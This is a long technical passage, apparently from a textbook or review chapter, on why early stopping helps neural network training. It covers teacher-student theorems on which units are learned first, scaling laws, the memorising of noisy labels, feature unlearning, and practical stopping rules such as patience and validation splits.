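Tian proved results about a different situation, in which training has already brought the gradient to zero or close to it. The proofs use the fact that a rectifier's output bends at a boundary, the set of inputs where the unit switches on. Two units are ε-aligned if the sine of the angle between their incoming weights is at most ε and their constants differ by at most ε. A student unit observes a teacher unit if the student unit is active at some of the training inputs on the teacher unit's boundary. An inactive unit has no gradient, so it can't respond to the bend.

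The simplest theorem assumes unlimited training inputs that fill a region around the origin. It also assumes that no two teacher units share a direction and that every teacher boundary crosses the region. If the gradient is zero on every batch, some student unit k observes teacher unit j, and αₖⱼ is not zero, then at least one student unit, not necessarily k, is exactly aligned with teacher unit j.

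The proof is easiest to follow with one input. Suppose the teacher has a unit σ(x − 1), which is flat up to x = 1 and rises from there, and student unit k is active for every x between 0 and 2. If the gradient is zero on every batch, gₖ(x) must be zero at each x in that range. The teacher's part of gₖ bends at x = 1, so the student's part must bend there by the same amount to cancel it. Units whose boundaries lie elsewhere are straight lines near x = 1, and a sum of straight lines has no bend, so some student unit must have its boundary exactly at x = 1. This argument doesn't determine on which side of the boundary that unit is active, so Tian's definition also allows a unit pointing the opposite way.

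This proof doesn't depend on the size of the bend, so a teacher unit of strength 0.001 needs a matching student unit just as one of strength 1 does. A second theorem shows that student units that match no teacher unit make zero combined contribution to the output if enough other student units observe them. Students at zero gradient therefore contain the whole teacher, including its weak units, and possibly some surplus units that have no combined effect on the output.

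### When the gradient is only small

Strength enters when the training set is finite and the gradient is small but not zero. Let K be the number of hidden units in the teacher and student together, and d the number of inputs. Tian shows that some student unit is ε-aligned with teacher unit j if a student unit k observes enough examples near j's boundary and, at every training input, each student unit's gradient signal has a size of at most

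αₖⱼ ε / (5K^(3/2) √d)

up to a constant that depends on the data. The number of examples must grow in proportion to K^(5/2) d²/ε. The theorem also requires 2d extra copies of each example, shifted slightly along each input axis in both directions.

The proof needs the shifted copies to measure bends. If a function is linear across three evenly spaced points, the sum of its outer values minus twice its middle value is zero. If the teacher's boundary runs between the points and no student boundary is nearby, the result is at least αₖⱼ times a small distance. The gradient signal must then be large at at least one of the three points, which contradicts the assumption that it is small everywhere.

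Suppose a teacher has two units of strengths 1 and 0.1, and a student has four units, 100 inputs and one output. The observing student unit has an outgoing weight of 1, and the constant is ignored. To guarantee that a student unit lies within 5.7 degrees of the strong teacher unit (ε = 0.1), the gradient signals must be no larger than 0.000136. For the weak unit, the limit is ten times smaller, 0.0000136. If training ends when the largest signal is 0.000136, the theorem guarantees a close match for the strong unit but nothing for the weak one, because it only bounds the sine of the weak unit's angle by 1, which is true of any two vectors.

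For deeper networks, Tian's result covers only the first hidden layer. Every unit in a later layer adds its own bends, and the number of examples required can grow exponentially with depth.

### Tian's experiments

The theorems don't determine what happens during training, so Tian also tracked individual units in simulations. The two-layer teachers had 100 inputs and 50 outputs, and the training set had 10,000 examples. In the runs that varied strength, the teacher had 20 hidden units, and the strength of unit j was proportional to 1/j^p. The units are equally strong when p = 0, but when p = 1 the last is a twentieth as strong as the first and contributes roughly a four-hundredth as much to the squared output.

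Tian counted a teacher unit as matched if its output across the evaluation inputs had a correlation above 0.95 with that of some student unit. The experiment used 32 random starts and students of several sizes, and recorded success rates after 5 and after 100 epochs. Students were more likely to match strong teacher units than weak ones, especially when p was large. Curves over time for each of the 20 teacher units showed that students with five times as many units as the teacher matched the strongest units very quickly and took a very long time to match the weakest.

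The experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs gave less evidence about the order of learning. Tian trained a convolutional network with four hidden layers of 64 channels, removed its weaker units, and used the rest as the teacher. Larger students matched this teacher better at every layer and classified new photographs more accurately. But the weaker units were gone and the analysis averaged over all the remaining ones, so the experiment can't show whether strong units are learned first in such a network.

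### Does this explain early stopping?

Tian concludes from the finite-sample theorem that, at a given gradient size, students will have matched strong teacher units but not weak ones. The paper adds that this "explains why early stopping" could help, and cites Caruana and colleagues, but that explanation goes well beyond the theorem.

A small gradient guarantees a match, but a student unit can also match a teacher unit while the gradient is large. The theorem therefore allows a student to match the weak unit first, for instance because one student unit happened to start close to it. The theorem also gives no number of steps after which the largest gradient signal drops below either threshold, and that signal need not fall steadily during training. On the plateau, the average gradient is close to zero although no student unit has matched a teacher unit, so it would be a poor sign of which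 units the student has matched. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the signals on individual examples are still large.

The labels are also free of noise, so the weak units are part of what the student should learn. Stopping before the student matches a unit of strength 0.1 saves computing time but leaves the error of 0.005 from missing that unit.

Noisy labels would make early stopping more useful, but with them the theorem no longer applies to a good student. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a student that copies the teacher perfectly still misses each label by about 0.1. For a unit with an outgoing weight of 1, the gradient signals are then also about 0.1, over 700 times the strong unit's threshold in the example. The signals can be small on every training example only if the student has also fitted the noise.

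Tian's remark therefore depends on two further results, that students learn strong units before weak ones and that they fit the noise after both.

### The order in time

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved the first for one class of networks. Their teacher has P hidden units with strengths a₁, a₂, … and weight vectors at right angles to one another. The inputs are independent standard normal variables. The student trains online on noiseless examples, starting from tiny weights. Each student unit's outgoing weight is tied to the squared length of its incoming weights, so the two layers grow together, as a and b did in the linear network.

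The activation function must be even (z and −z give the same output) and have no linear or quadratic term in its Hermite expansion. The Hermite polynomial z⁴ − 6z² + 3 is an example. With such a function, the student can't make progress by learning an average of the teacher's units, as it does on the plateau with tanh or rectifiers, so it has to find each unit separately.

Let q be the squared overlap between a student unit and a teacher unit of strength a. With the polynomial above (suitably scaled), q at first obeys

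dq/dt ≈ 8aq²

and so q(t) = 1/(1/q₀ − 8at), which shoots up near t = 1/(8aq₀). With 1,000 inputs, a typical q₀ is about 0.001. For a teacher unit of strength 1 the critical time is 125. The squared overlap is still only 0.005 at t = 100, but it reaches 0.025 at t = 120 and 0.125 at t = 124. For a teacher unit of strength 0.1 the critical time is 1,250, and at t = 125 the squared overlap has gone from 0.0010 to just 0.0011. The final rise to a near-perfect match takes very little time by comparison.

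Random starting values matter more here than in the linear network. Halving q₀ doubles the time a teacher unit takes to be learned, whereas halving u₀ in the linear network adds only 0.35/s. The student first learns the teacher unit with the largest product aq₀. A teacher unit of strength 1 whose best student unit starts at q₀ = 0.002 has a critical time of 62.5. One of strength 0.5 with a student unit at 0.005 has a critical time of 50, so the student matches the weaker unit first. In a wide student, however, every teacher unit has several student units that start relatively close to it, and the best starting overlaps differ only by logarithmic factors. Luck can therefore change the order in which teacher units of similar strength are learned, but it rarely puts a very weak one ahead of a very strong one.

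Once a student unit has matched a teacher unit, that teacher unit no longer contributes to the error and stops attracting other student units. Those student units can still match the next teacher unit, and any that never match one stay close to zero.

### Many steps make a smooth curve

Suppose the strength of unit p is proportional to p^(−b), with b above 1/2. Ren and colleagues show that the student then matches unit p abruptly, at a time proportional to p^b (ignoring logarithmic factors). Each match removes an amount of error proportional to p^(−2b). Summing over the units not yet matched at time t gives a remaining error that falls as t^(−(2b−1)/b). The numbers below are for b = 1, a very large teacher and equal starting overlaps.

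| Time, relative to the first match | Teacher units matched | Share of the error remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 10 | 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.6% |

When a teacher has hundreds of steadily weaker units, the student matches each one suddenly, but the total error falls smoothly, by roughly a factor of ten for each tenfold increase in training. The error curve has no long flat stretch that would suggest stopping after a particular unit. The stopping points are much clearer for the three-unit teacher of strengths 1, 0.5 and 0.1.

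A student with m units learns about the m strongest teacher units, again ignoring logarithmic factors, and its error levels off at a value proportional to m^(1−2b). As in the linear network, a small student finishes training having learned roughly what a larger one learns partway through. When Ren and colleagues trained students of different widths on a teacher with 1,024 units, 2,048 inputs and b = 0.8, the error fell slightly faster than predicted as the computing budget grew.

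The theorem requires far more inputs than teacher units and a very small learning rate, and it excludes rectifiers and tanh, which have linear parts. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) removes one restriction by treating the purely quadratic function z² − 1. For a single teacher direction, the equation is again du/dt = 2u(s − u), apart from constants. The paper finds that strong directions are again learned before weak ones, each in a time proportional to one over its strength, and that the error follows the same power law.

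Quadratic units can fit a teacher without specialising, so a teacher direction counts as learned here when the student's weight vectors together span it. Strong directions are therefore learned before weak ones even without specialisation. The directions also interfere with one another more than in Ren and colleagues' case. In an example with strengths of 2 and 1, the student's alignment with the weaker direction did not rise steadily. Ben Arous and colleagues' theorem for actual training steps covers a procedure that keeps the student's weight vectors at right angles throughout and rescales them at the end, but they saw a similar power law in a simulation with ordinary online training.

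In both papers the student sees only fresh, noiseless examples, so longer training keeps helping until the student runs out of units. When the number of examples is limited, no method can learn the weakest units, as *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) shows for the best possible estimator. Its teacher has two hidden layers, and the strength of the i-th unit in the second layer falls as i^(−b), with b again above 1/2. Below a critical number of examples, the estimator learns nothing. Above it, the number of second-layer units it can learn from n examples grows as n^(1/(2b)), until it has learned them all. With b = 1, learning twice as many units takes four times as many examples. A student therefore loses nothing by stopping before it reaches units that cannot be learned from its training data.

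## Why fitting the noise comes later

Even when a network learns strong units before weak ones, early stopping lowers the error only if the rest of training would add more noise than signal.

### When leaving something out pays

In the linear model, leaving a direction unlearned costs w², the squared true weight. Learning it completely costs v = σ²/(nL) on average, the variance of the estimated weight. Leaving it out is therefore better than learning it completely when

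w² < σ²/(nL)

Multiplying both sides by L gives w²L < σ²/n. The left side is the variance that the direction contributes to the labels, and the right side is the noise variance divided by the number of examples. With 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, a direction must account for a label variance of at least 0.01 to be worth learning in full. The narrow direction in the earlier two-direction example accounted for only 0.0005.

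All directions share one stopping time, so the best time depends on their total error. Suppose 51 directions are still unlearned, each with v = 0.01. Fifty contain only noise, and the other has a true weight of 1. Stopping now leaves a total error of 1 in these directions, while training to the end leaves 0.51. Training should therefore continue, even though all but one of these directions contain only noise.

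A similar comparison works roughly for the teacher with three units of strengths 1, 0.5 and 0.1. In a linear model, each fully learned weight adds v × L = σ²/n to the prediction error. A network close to the right solution behaves almost like a linear model in its weights, so learning a unit with 100 incoming weights adds about 100σ²/n. With a noise variance of 0.25 and 1,000 examples, that is 0.025. Learning the second unit removes an error of 0.125, which is more than it adds, but learning the third removes only 0.005. Learning the third unit reduces the overall error only with more than 5,000 examples. If the student has three surplus units that fit noise in the same period, each adding a similar error, the number rises to 20,000.

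### Concentrated signal, scattered noise

The noise in a training set can be larger in total than the signal and still take longer to learn, because it is spread over many components. In Lampinen and Ganguli's linear networks, the noise has a total squared strength of about 50, compared with 9 for a single signal component of strength 3. But the noise is divided among 50 components, none stronger than 1.71, and a network with two layers of weights learns strong components first.

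The table uses their formulas with starting strengths of 0.001. Each error is the squared error on new inputs, counting only that component.

| Component | Strength in the training data | Time to half strength | Error if left out | Error if learned fully |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher, strength 3 | 3.25 | 1.24 | 9 | 1.67 |
| Teacher, strength 1.5 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 2.25 | 2.17 |
| Teacher, strength 1 | 1.73 | 2.15 | 1 | 3 |
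| Strongest noise | 1.71 | 2.18 | 0 | 2.91 |

The student learns the strong component well before any noise. It learns the component of strength 1 at almost the same time as the strongest noise, and learning that component fully triples the error because the noise has distorted it so much. Learning a component fully reduces the error only if its strength is above about 1.48. A student that must either learn a component fully or leave it out should therefore leave out those between 0.84 and 1.48, even though they are real and leave a trace in the data.

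The tendency to learn strong components of the data before weak ones explains why early stopping helps when the useful components are stronger than the noise components. It gives no reason to stop early if the noise is concentrated in a few strong components and the signal is scattered across many weak ones.

### Correct labels before wrong ones

In image classification, label noise usually means wrong labels, and experiments had shown by 2017 that networks fit these late in training. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels.

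The paper also measured how complicated the learned function was at each stage by searching for a tiny change to each image, at most 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, that altered the predicted class. The share of images with such a change grew greatly as the networks went from fitting real structure to fitting noise. So memorising wrong labels required a function with many more class boundaries near the data.

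One result from Arpit and colleagues fits less well with the idea that memorising is simply harmful. When some of the MNIST training examples were noise, reaching the best validation accuracy took a larger network than it did with clean data. They suggested that spare capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real examples. They did not see the same need for a larger network with random labels on CIFAR-10.

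Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that a network fits correct labels before wrong ones for a simple kind of data. The inputs form tight clusters, all points in a cluster have the same true label, and a fraction of the labels in each cluster are wrong. For example, a cluster might contain 100 nearly identical inputs, 80 labelled +1 and 20 wrongly labelled −1. A network easily learns to give them all the same output, and the best common output is the average label, 0.6. This is closer to +1 than to −1, so the network classifies all 100 inputs correctly, including the 20 with wrong labels.

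To also fit the wrong labels, the network must give very different outputs for nearly identical inputs. Li and colleagues prove that this requires the weights to move a distance at least proportional to the gap between the labels divided by the distance between the inputs, as long as the weights stay within a certain range of their starting values. A short training run can't move the weights far, so stopping early rules out such solutions.

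For labels of +1 and −1, the theorem holds when up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster are wrong. Training stops after at most about as many steps as there are clusters, and the required network width does not depend on the number of examples. In a simulation with 400 points in two clusters, the network classified well after a few steps, but by step 4,500 it had fitted the wrong labels too. On MNIST, a network with 4.8 million weights that stopped early gave nearly all training images their true class, even when half of the images had random labels.

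The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, whose output weights are fixed and whose incoming weights stay near their starting values. The hidden units therefore change little, and the proof works much like the linear theory. The network learns a cluster's average label along wide directions and the differences within the cluster along narrow ones. Later work has extended the result to networks whose hidden units do change. However, the deep networks in the cats-and-dogs experiment predicted best after memorising the random labels.

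### How a network memorises a wrong label

In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, Han and colleagues (2025) study how a small convolutional network with ReLU activations and fixed output weights memorises individual examples. Each input has two halves. One half contains a fixed pattern, multiplied by +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the other half is random. Each hidden unit applies the same weights to both halves.

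A unit's weights are its starting weights plus γ times the pattern and ρᵢ times the random half of each training example i. Every correctly labelled example pushes γ up and every mislabelled one pushes it down, so γ grows as long as most labels are right. Only example i can change ρᵢ. In the simulation, with 100 examples, 2,000 numbers in each half and a tenth of the labels flipped, the update equations imply that γ at first grows about eight times as fast as any one ρᵢ. This happens because all the examples share the pattern, even though it is weaker than the random half of any single example.

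For a mislabelled example, γ pushes the output towards the true class and ρᵢ pushes it towards the wrong label. At the end of the first stage γ is larger, so the network predicts the true class of every example, including the mislabelled ones. The loss is then at most ln 2 for each correctly labelled example and at least ln 2 for each mislabelled one, so it separates the two groups exactly.

The gradient from an example shrinks as the network fits it, so once the network has fitted the correctly labelled examples, the mislabelled ones supply a growing share of the gradient. Their ρᵢ keep growing, and γ may fall for a while. By the time the training loss is close to zero, ρᵢ exceeds γ for a constant fraction of the mislabelled examples, and the network has memorised their labels.

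Han and colleagues prove that stopping after the first stage gives a test error that is exponentially small in d/n, where d is the size of each half and n is the number of examples. If training continues until the loss converges, the error is at least half the smaller of the two flipping probabilities, or 5% when a tenth of the labels are wrong. This lower bound depends on an unusual test set, in which each input reuses the random half of some training example with new noise added. Han and colleagues intend the reused halves to represent misleading features, such as backgrounds, that recur in new images. If the random halves were new, they would overlap little with the memorised ones, so training to convergence would probably do much less harm.

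In one experiment with photographs, a VGG network learned to tell aeroplanes from cars, with 20% of the labels flipped. Its accuracy on the mislabelled images, measured against their wrong labels, fell at first and later rose to 100%. Throughout training, its test accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on clean labels. An attribution method, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, highlighted wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41 but scattered background at epochs 81 and 121. The theory assumes random flips and a balance between the pattern's strength, the noise and the number of examples. The order of learning may differ when people mislabel images because they look alike.

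### One hidden direction and many units

Output weights are fixed in both of these theories. Montanari and Urbani let them train, and found that their growth determines when overfitting starts. Their student has m hidden units and computes

f(x) = (1/m) Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x)

where each wᵢ has length 1. The labels are y = φ(u·x) + noise, so they depend on the input only through one hidden direction u. Training uses gradient flow on a fixed set of n examples with d inputs each. All the output weights start at the same value, which does not depend on m, and the units then behave alike. Two numbers describe most of what happens: the common output weight a and the overlap R between a unit and the hidden direction.

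| Time t | Output weight a | Overlap R | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Of order 1 | Of order 1 | Rises | Training and test error fall together |
| Between 1 and m | Grows but stays well below √m | Stays high | Training error falls slowly, test error is roughly constant |
| From about m | Reaches order √m | Falls to order 1/√m | Training error goes to zero, test error rises |

In the first period, the units turn towards u. If the student's activation function is the same as φ, a and R both approach 1 and the test error approaches the minimum set by the noise. The training error is almost the same as the test error, because the student has not yet fitted any noise. In the second period, the student begins to fit noise, but too little to create a noticeable gap between the two errors.

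Fitting the noise completely requires large output weights. Because the student averages its units, random differences between them mostly cancel, and only large output weights can turn them into a function that fits random labels. By a theorem of Bartlett's, the average size of the output weights must be at least proportional to τ√(n/d), where τ is the standard deviation of the noise. Montanari and Urbani keep n/(md) fixed, so this threshold grows like √m. With n/(md) = 0.3 and τ = 0.3, it is about 1.6 for 100 units and 16 for 10,000, up to a constant factor that depends on the activation function. Learning the hidden direction requires output weights of order 1 at any width.

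After the student has learned the feature, the output weights at first grow at a rate proportional to 1/m, so their growth becomes noticeable only when t is of order m. Larger networks therefore overfit later. When the labels were pure noise, the training error also hardly changed until t was of order m. But the number of examples in this comparison grows in proportion to the network's width, so the result does not imply that widening a network delays overfitting on a dataset of fixed size.

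The growth of a also explains why the student unlearns the feature. The part of its output that is linear in u·x is proportional to aR, and the cubic part to aR³. With a = 1 and R = 1, both are 1. With a = 100 and R = 0.01, aR is still 1 but aR³ is only 0.0001. The student therefore keeps the linear part of the rule and loses the nonlinear part. Its units, now almost at right angles to u, are free to fit the labels. It then predicts about as well as a method with fixed features.

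One can estimate how much late training raises the test error for a rule with a linear and a cubic part, an example from Montanari and Urbani. Noise alone gives an error of 0.045 (half the mean squared error). Montanari and Urbani's formula for interpolating networks with large output weights gives a final error between 0.13 and 0.15. Forgetting the cubic part adds 0.083, and the random variation from fitting every label adds at most 0.021. Most of the late rise here therefore comes from forgetting the cubic part, and little of it comes from fitting the noise.

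A student that starts with output weights of order √m skips feature learning. It soon learns the best linear approximation to the rule and then fits the remaining labels without learning the nonlinear part. Stopping early can prevent some overfitting, but the student still won't have learned the nonlinear part.

### What is proved about the three periods

The account of the three periods rests largely on an approximation. Montanari and Urbani replace each example's fitting error, a complicated random function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. They then use methods from statistical physics to derive equations for a and R when n and d are very large. They solve these equations numerically and work out their behaviour for large m. Simulations of actual networks, trained by stochastic gradient descent with 200 inputs, agreed well with the equations.

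Two results hold without the Gaussian approximation. First, the output weights grow at most linearly in time, and for bounded activation functions the gap between test and training error is at most a constant times (a₀ + a₁t)²/√m, where a₀ is the starting size of the output weights and a₁ limits their growth rate. The gap therefore stays small while t is much less than m^(1/4). For m = 10,000 units, m^(1/4) is 10, whereas the approximate theory puts the start of overfitting at a time of order 10,000. Second, the student follows the predicted feature-learning equations up to a time that grows like the cube root of log m. Montanari and Urbani have not proved that overfitting begins at a time of order m or that the student then unlearns the feature. Their numerical solutions also do not settle how long the change takes.

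### Losing a feature without fitting noise

The overlap can also fall without overfitting. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, studied nearly the same student with fresh examples at every step, so it could not memorise labels. In the limit of many units, the overlap R changes quickly and the output weight a changes slowly. R soon settles near a curve of values that depend on a, and the pair then drifts along this curve. In some cases the drift takes R back towards zero, and the student unlearns the feature.

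The direction of the drift depends on the nonlinear part of the rule and on the starting output weights. A strong leading nonlinear term promotes unlearning, and larger starting output weights reduce it. If the quadratic part of the student's activation function has the opposite sign to that of the rule, the student's quadratic output makes its predictions worse. The student can remove most of this quadratic output, while keeping the linear part, by making a large and R small.

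In the limit that Imai and colleagues study, training follows the gradient of the error on new data, so this error never rises. A student that unlearns a feature there still predicts better as training goes on, and stopping it early would be a mistake. In Montanari and Urbani's case, the error on new data does rise, which is why stopping early helps.

### A limited window for the signal

Noise can also hide the teacher's signal while the student still retains it. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026) show this in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, using a linear model with N inputs and N outputs. The teacher is a single direction v with strength θ, and the labels contain noise. Half of the input directions are fast, with a singular value of 1, and half are slow, with a value of 0.1. Learning speed is proportional to the square of the singular value, so the slow directions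 take 100 times as long to learn. By the end of training, the noise in the weights is ten times as large in the slow directions as in the fast ones.

Coeurdoux and colleagues track the eigenvalues of the sum of the student's weight matrix and its transpose. Noise produces a continuous band of eigenvalues. If the teacher's signal is strong enough, one eigenvalue lies outside the band, and its eigenvector points partly along v, so one can estimate the teacher's direction from the weights. Learning along the fast directions makes this possible early in training. Learning along the slow directions then adds noise to the weights, which widens the band until it may include the separate eigenvalue. The teacher's contribution to the weights keeps growing, unlike the overlap in Montanari and Urbani's network.

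Their main simulation used N = 500, as many examples as inputs, and 20 independent runs, at times from 0.1 to 2,000. With θ = 6, the separate eigenvalue appeared at intermediate times and later vanished into the band. Depending on θ, there are three possible outcomes:

- Weak signal: no eigenvalue ever leaves the band, so no stopping time reveals the teacher. In these settings, this happens for θ below about 1.69.
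- Intermediate signal: the eigenvalue stands apart only during a limited window, and the best time to stop for recovering the teacher's direction lies inside it.
- Strong signal: the eigenvalue leaves the band and stays outside however long training lasts.

With fewer examples than inputs, the teacher has to be stronger. If there are a hundredth as many examples as inputs, θ must be at least about 41 for the signal to appear at any point in training.

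When all input directions have equal variance, there is no window in which the signal stands out and then disappears. The strength needed for the signal to stand out keeps falling with time, from 9.5 at t = 0.1 to 0.92 at t = 1 and finally to 0.71, so a teacher of strength 1 stands out from about t = 0.9 onward. Coeurdoux and colleagues also showed that the required strength keeps falling when the variances are almost equal, so a window opens only if they differ by more than a certain amount.

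The division into three outcomes is a conjecture. The equation for the separate eigenvalue has been proved, but ruling out a fourth outcome would require showing that the required strength either falls throughout training or falls once and then rises once. The formula for that strength is complicated, and so far the evidence for unequal variances is numerical. Simulations with a continuous range of singular values from 0.1 to 5 produced the same three outcomes. Teachers of strength 1 or less were never visible, those of strength 2 and 3 were visible for a while, and one of strength 10 stayed visible.

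The window also appeared in a network with two layers of weights and a tanh between them, trained on the same kind of data with θ = 15. In both layers, some eigenvalues separated from the band at about t = 0.5, and none were still separate by t = 20. In a small model of attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, only one of the three weight matrices showed a clear window. Another developed separate eigenvalues that were unrelated to the teacher.

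The best time to read the teacher's direction from the weights is not necessarily the best time to stop training if the goal is prediction. Coeurdoux and colleagues leave the exact link to the test error for later work. As in the two-direction example, noise in the slow weights has little effect on predictions if new inputs vary little along those directions. The student may therefore still predict well after the teacher's eigenvalue has disappeared into the band.

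## How the stopping point is chosen

The best stopping time in these theories depends on quantities that nobody training a real network knows in advance, such as the strength of the signal. In practice, people usually choose when to stop by measuring the network's performance on held-out examples.

### Patience

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside part of the data as a validation set and train only on the rest.
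2. After every so many steps or epochs, measure the error on the validation set.
3. If this error is the lowest so far, save a copy of the weights (a checkpoint) in place of the previous copy.
4. Stop when a fixed number of evaluations in a row have failed to beat the lowest error. This number is the patience.
5. Return the saved weights, not the final ones.

The error in step 2 can be the loss, the share of mistakes or even the frequency of some unwanted behaviour. Suppose that someone evaluates a network every five epochs and gets these invented results:

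| Evaluation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validation error | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

With a patience of 3, training stops at evaluation 6 and returns the network from evaluation 3, which has an error of 0.31. With a patience of 4, the error reaches a new low at evaluation 7, before the patience runs out, and the count restarts. Training then continues to evaluation 12 and returns the network from evaluation 8, which has an error of 0.28. Raising the patience by one here doubles the training time and cuts the error by about a tenth.

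No patience setting can guarantee that the error won't fall lower later, and the test error of some networks does fall a second time. *EarlyStopping* (2025), which describes a software package for stopping rules, explains more generally that a rule applied during training can't be guaranteed to stop at the best time overall, because the amount of error that further training would remove is still unknown.

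### What longer training buys

*Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation* (Prechelt, 1998) compares 14 stopping rules of three kinds. GL rules stop when the validation error exceeds its lowest value so far by a given percentage. UP rules stop when it has risen in each of a given number of successive five-epoch intervals. PQ rules divide the percentage excess measured by GL rules by a measure of how fast the training error is still changing, which delays stopping while the network is learning quickly. On the invented list, a patience of 3 misses the second dip. UP3, which requires three rises in a row, would find it because the error fell slightly at evaluation 6, and would stop at evaluation 11.

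The 12 problems had between 214 and 7,200 examples, and the networks had one or two hidden layers with at most 32 units in total. Prechelt used half of each dataset for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing. He carried out 1,296 training runs and applied every rule to each run, so differences in starting weights could not favour one rule over another. Each rule returned the network with the lowest validation error seen before it stopped training.

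| Rule | Training time (GL2 = 1) | Test error (GL2 = 1) | Runs in which it found the lowest validation error found by any rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UP2 | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL2 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP4 | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| UP6 | 2.38 | 0.990 | 74% |
| PQ3 | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |

The slowest rule gave a test error about 4% lower than the fastest but took four times as long. Prechelt therefore recommends a fast rule unless such a small improvement is worth the extra time. On one problem, the validation error passed through 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The lowest, at epoch 205, was only 1.1% below the first deep minimum, at epoch 45.

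Prechelt compared the rules only with one another, so his results don't show how far they fell short of oracle stopping. He also used a single training algorithm and left open whether the results hold for others.

### What holding out data costs

Examples in the validation set can't contribute to the gradient. Amari, Murata and colleagues (1997), in *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation*, calculated when this loss outweighs the benefit of stopping. A student network learns from a teacher of the same size, with m weights and a much larger number n of examples. If a fraction h of the examples goes into the validation set, the error above the unavoidable minimum is on average

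(2m − 1)/(4(1 − h)n) + 1/(4hn)

The first term grows when fewer examples remain for training, and the second grows when the validation set is too small to locate the stopping point well. The sum is smallest when h is about 1/√(2m). The table gives n times the error for 100 weights.

| Method | Error above the minimum, times n |
| --- | --- |
| Complete training on all examples | 50.0 |
| Oracle stopping on all examples | 49.75 |
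| Hold out 7% (the best fraction) | 57.1 |
| Hold out 20% | 63.4 |
| Hold out a third | 75.4 |

Even stopping at the best possible point gains only half a per cent, and any practical version loses far more than that. With so many examples, the fully trained weights are very close to the true ones, and the starting weights are far away by comparison. The weights therefore approach their final values from a direction unrelated to the error in those values. Half the time they are closest to the true weights at the end of training, and otherwise they come only slightly closer earlier on.

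With fewer examples, training typically ends further from the true weights. Most paths then pass closer to them on the way than at the end, so stopping early helps. Amari and colleagues offer this as an intuitive picture, not a proof.

Amari, Murata and colleagues simulated a network with 108 weights in an earlier conference paper, *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*. With more than about 30 examples per weight, complete training on all the data gave the lowest error. With fewer, using held-out data to decide when to stop helped a great deal. Sarle gives the same figure of 30 as a rule of thumb for avoiding most overfitting, and suggests that 5 may be enough when the data are free of noise. The exact boundary probably depends on the training method. Amari and colleagues used conjugate gradient, which overfitted badly in Caruana and colleagues' curve-fitting experiment.

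When there are about as many examples as weights, or fewer, Amari and colleagues advise against a single split into training and validation sets, because it wastes scarce data. They suggest penalising the weights or rotating the validation set through the data instead. Advani and Saxe found that overtraining was worst when the numbers of examples and weights were equal, so early stopping can be most useful when few examples can be spared to choose the stopping time.

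Retraining on all the data for the number of steps selected in the first run can recover part of what was lost by holding out validation data. The extra examples shift the best stopping time slightly. By the formula for a single direction, 25% more examples lengthen it by about 5% when the direction's squared signal is 100 times its noise.

### What the best time depends on

In least squares, the best time for a single direction depends on the signal, the noise and the variance of the inputs. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, extend the analysis to learning rates that change during training. After k steps with learning rates η₁, η₂, …, ηₖ, a direction with input variance L still has this fraction of its original gap:

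(1 − η₁L)(1 − η₂L)…(1 − ηₖL)

The number of training steps means little without the learning rates. If the learning rate at step k is η/k² and ηL = 0.1, 84% of the gap remains however long training lasts, because the learning rate shrinks too quickly. Sonthalia and colleagues give an estimate of the best stopping time that also works when the inputs vary much more along some directions than others, and they tested it on synthetic and real data.

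Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, studied a linear model on fixed features. The variance of the i-th feature falls like i^(−1−α). The labels are clean, but every weight update contains random noise of strength T, as a stand-in for the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. When this noise is strong, the best stopping time is

t* = α / (2(1 + α)T)

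The training error here is a sum over examples, not an average, so each direction learns at a speed proportional to the number of examples P. The formula does not contain P, so doubling the number of examples doubles the learning done by the same t*. The amount of learning to allow before stopping is therefore proportional to P/T, the amount of data relative to the noise.

The lowest error also falls with P/T, as (P/T)^(−α/(1+α)), until the number of features limits it. With α = 0.5, as in the simulations, eight times as many examples halve the error. A penalty on the weights hardly changed the best stopping time or the lowest error, but it reduced the later rise in error, which makes stopping too late less harmful.

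### Stopping when the training error reaches the noise

If the noise level is known, the training error alone can indicate when to stop. Suppose the noise in the labels has a standard deviation of 0.5. Even the true rule then has a root-mean-square error of about 0.5 on the training labels, so a model with a much smaller training error has fitted some of the noise. The discrepancy principle is to stop as soon as the training error falls to or below the noise level times a safety factor slightly above 1. With a factor of 1.1, the threshold is 0.55, so if the successive training errors are 1.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.53 and 0.49, training stops at 0.53.

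Jahn, Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle*, proved that this works for stochastic gradient descent under the following assumptions:

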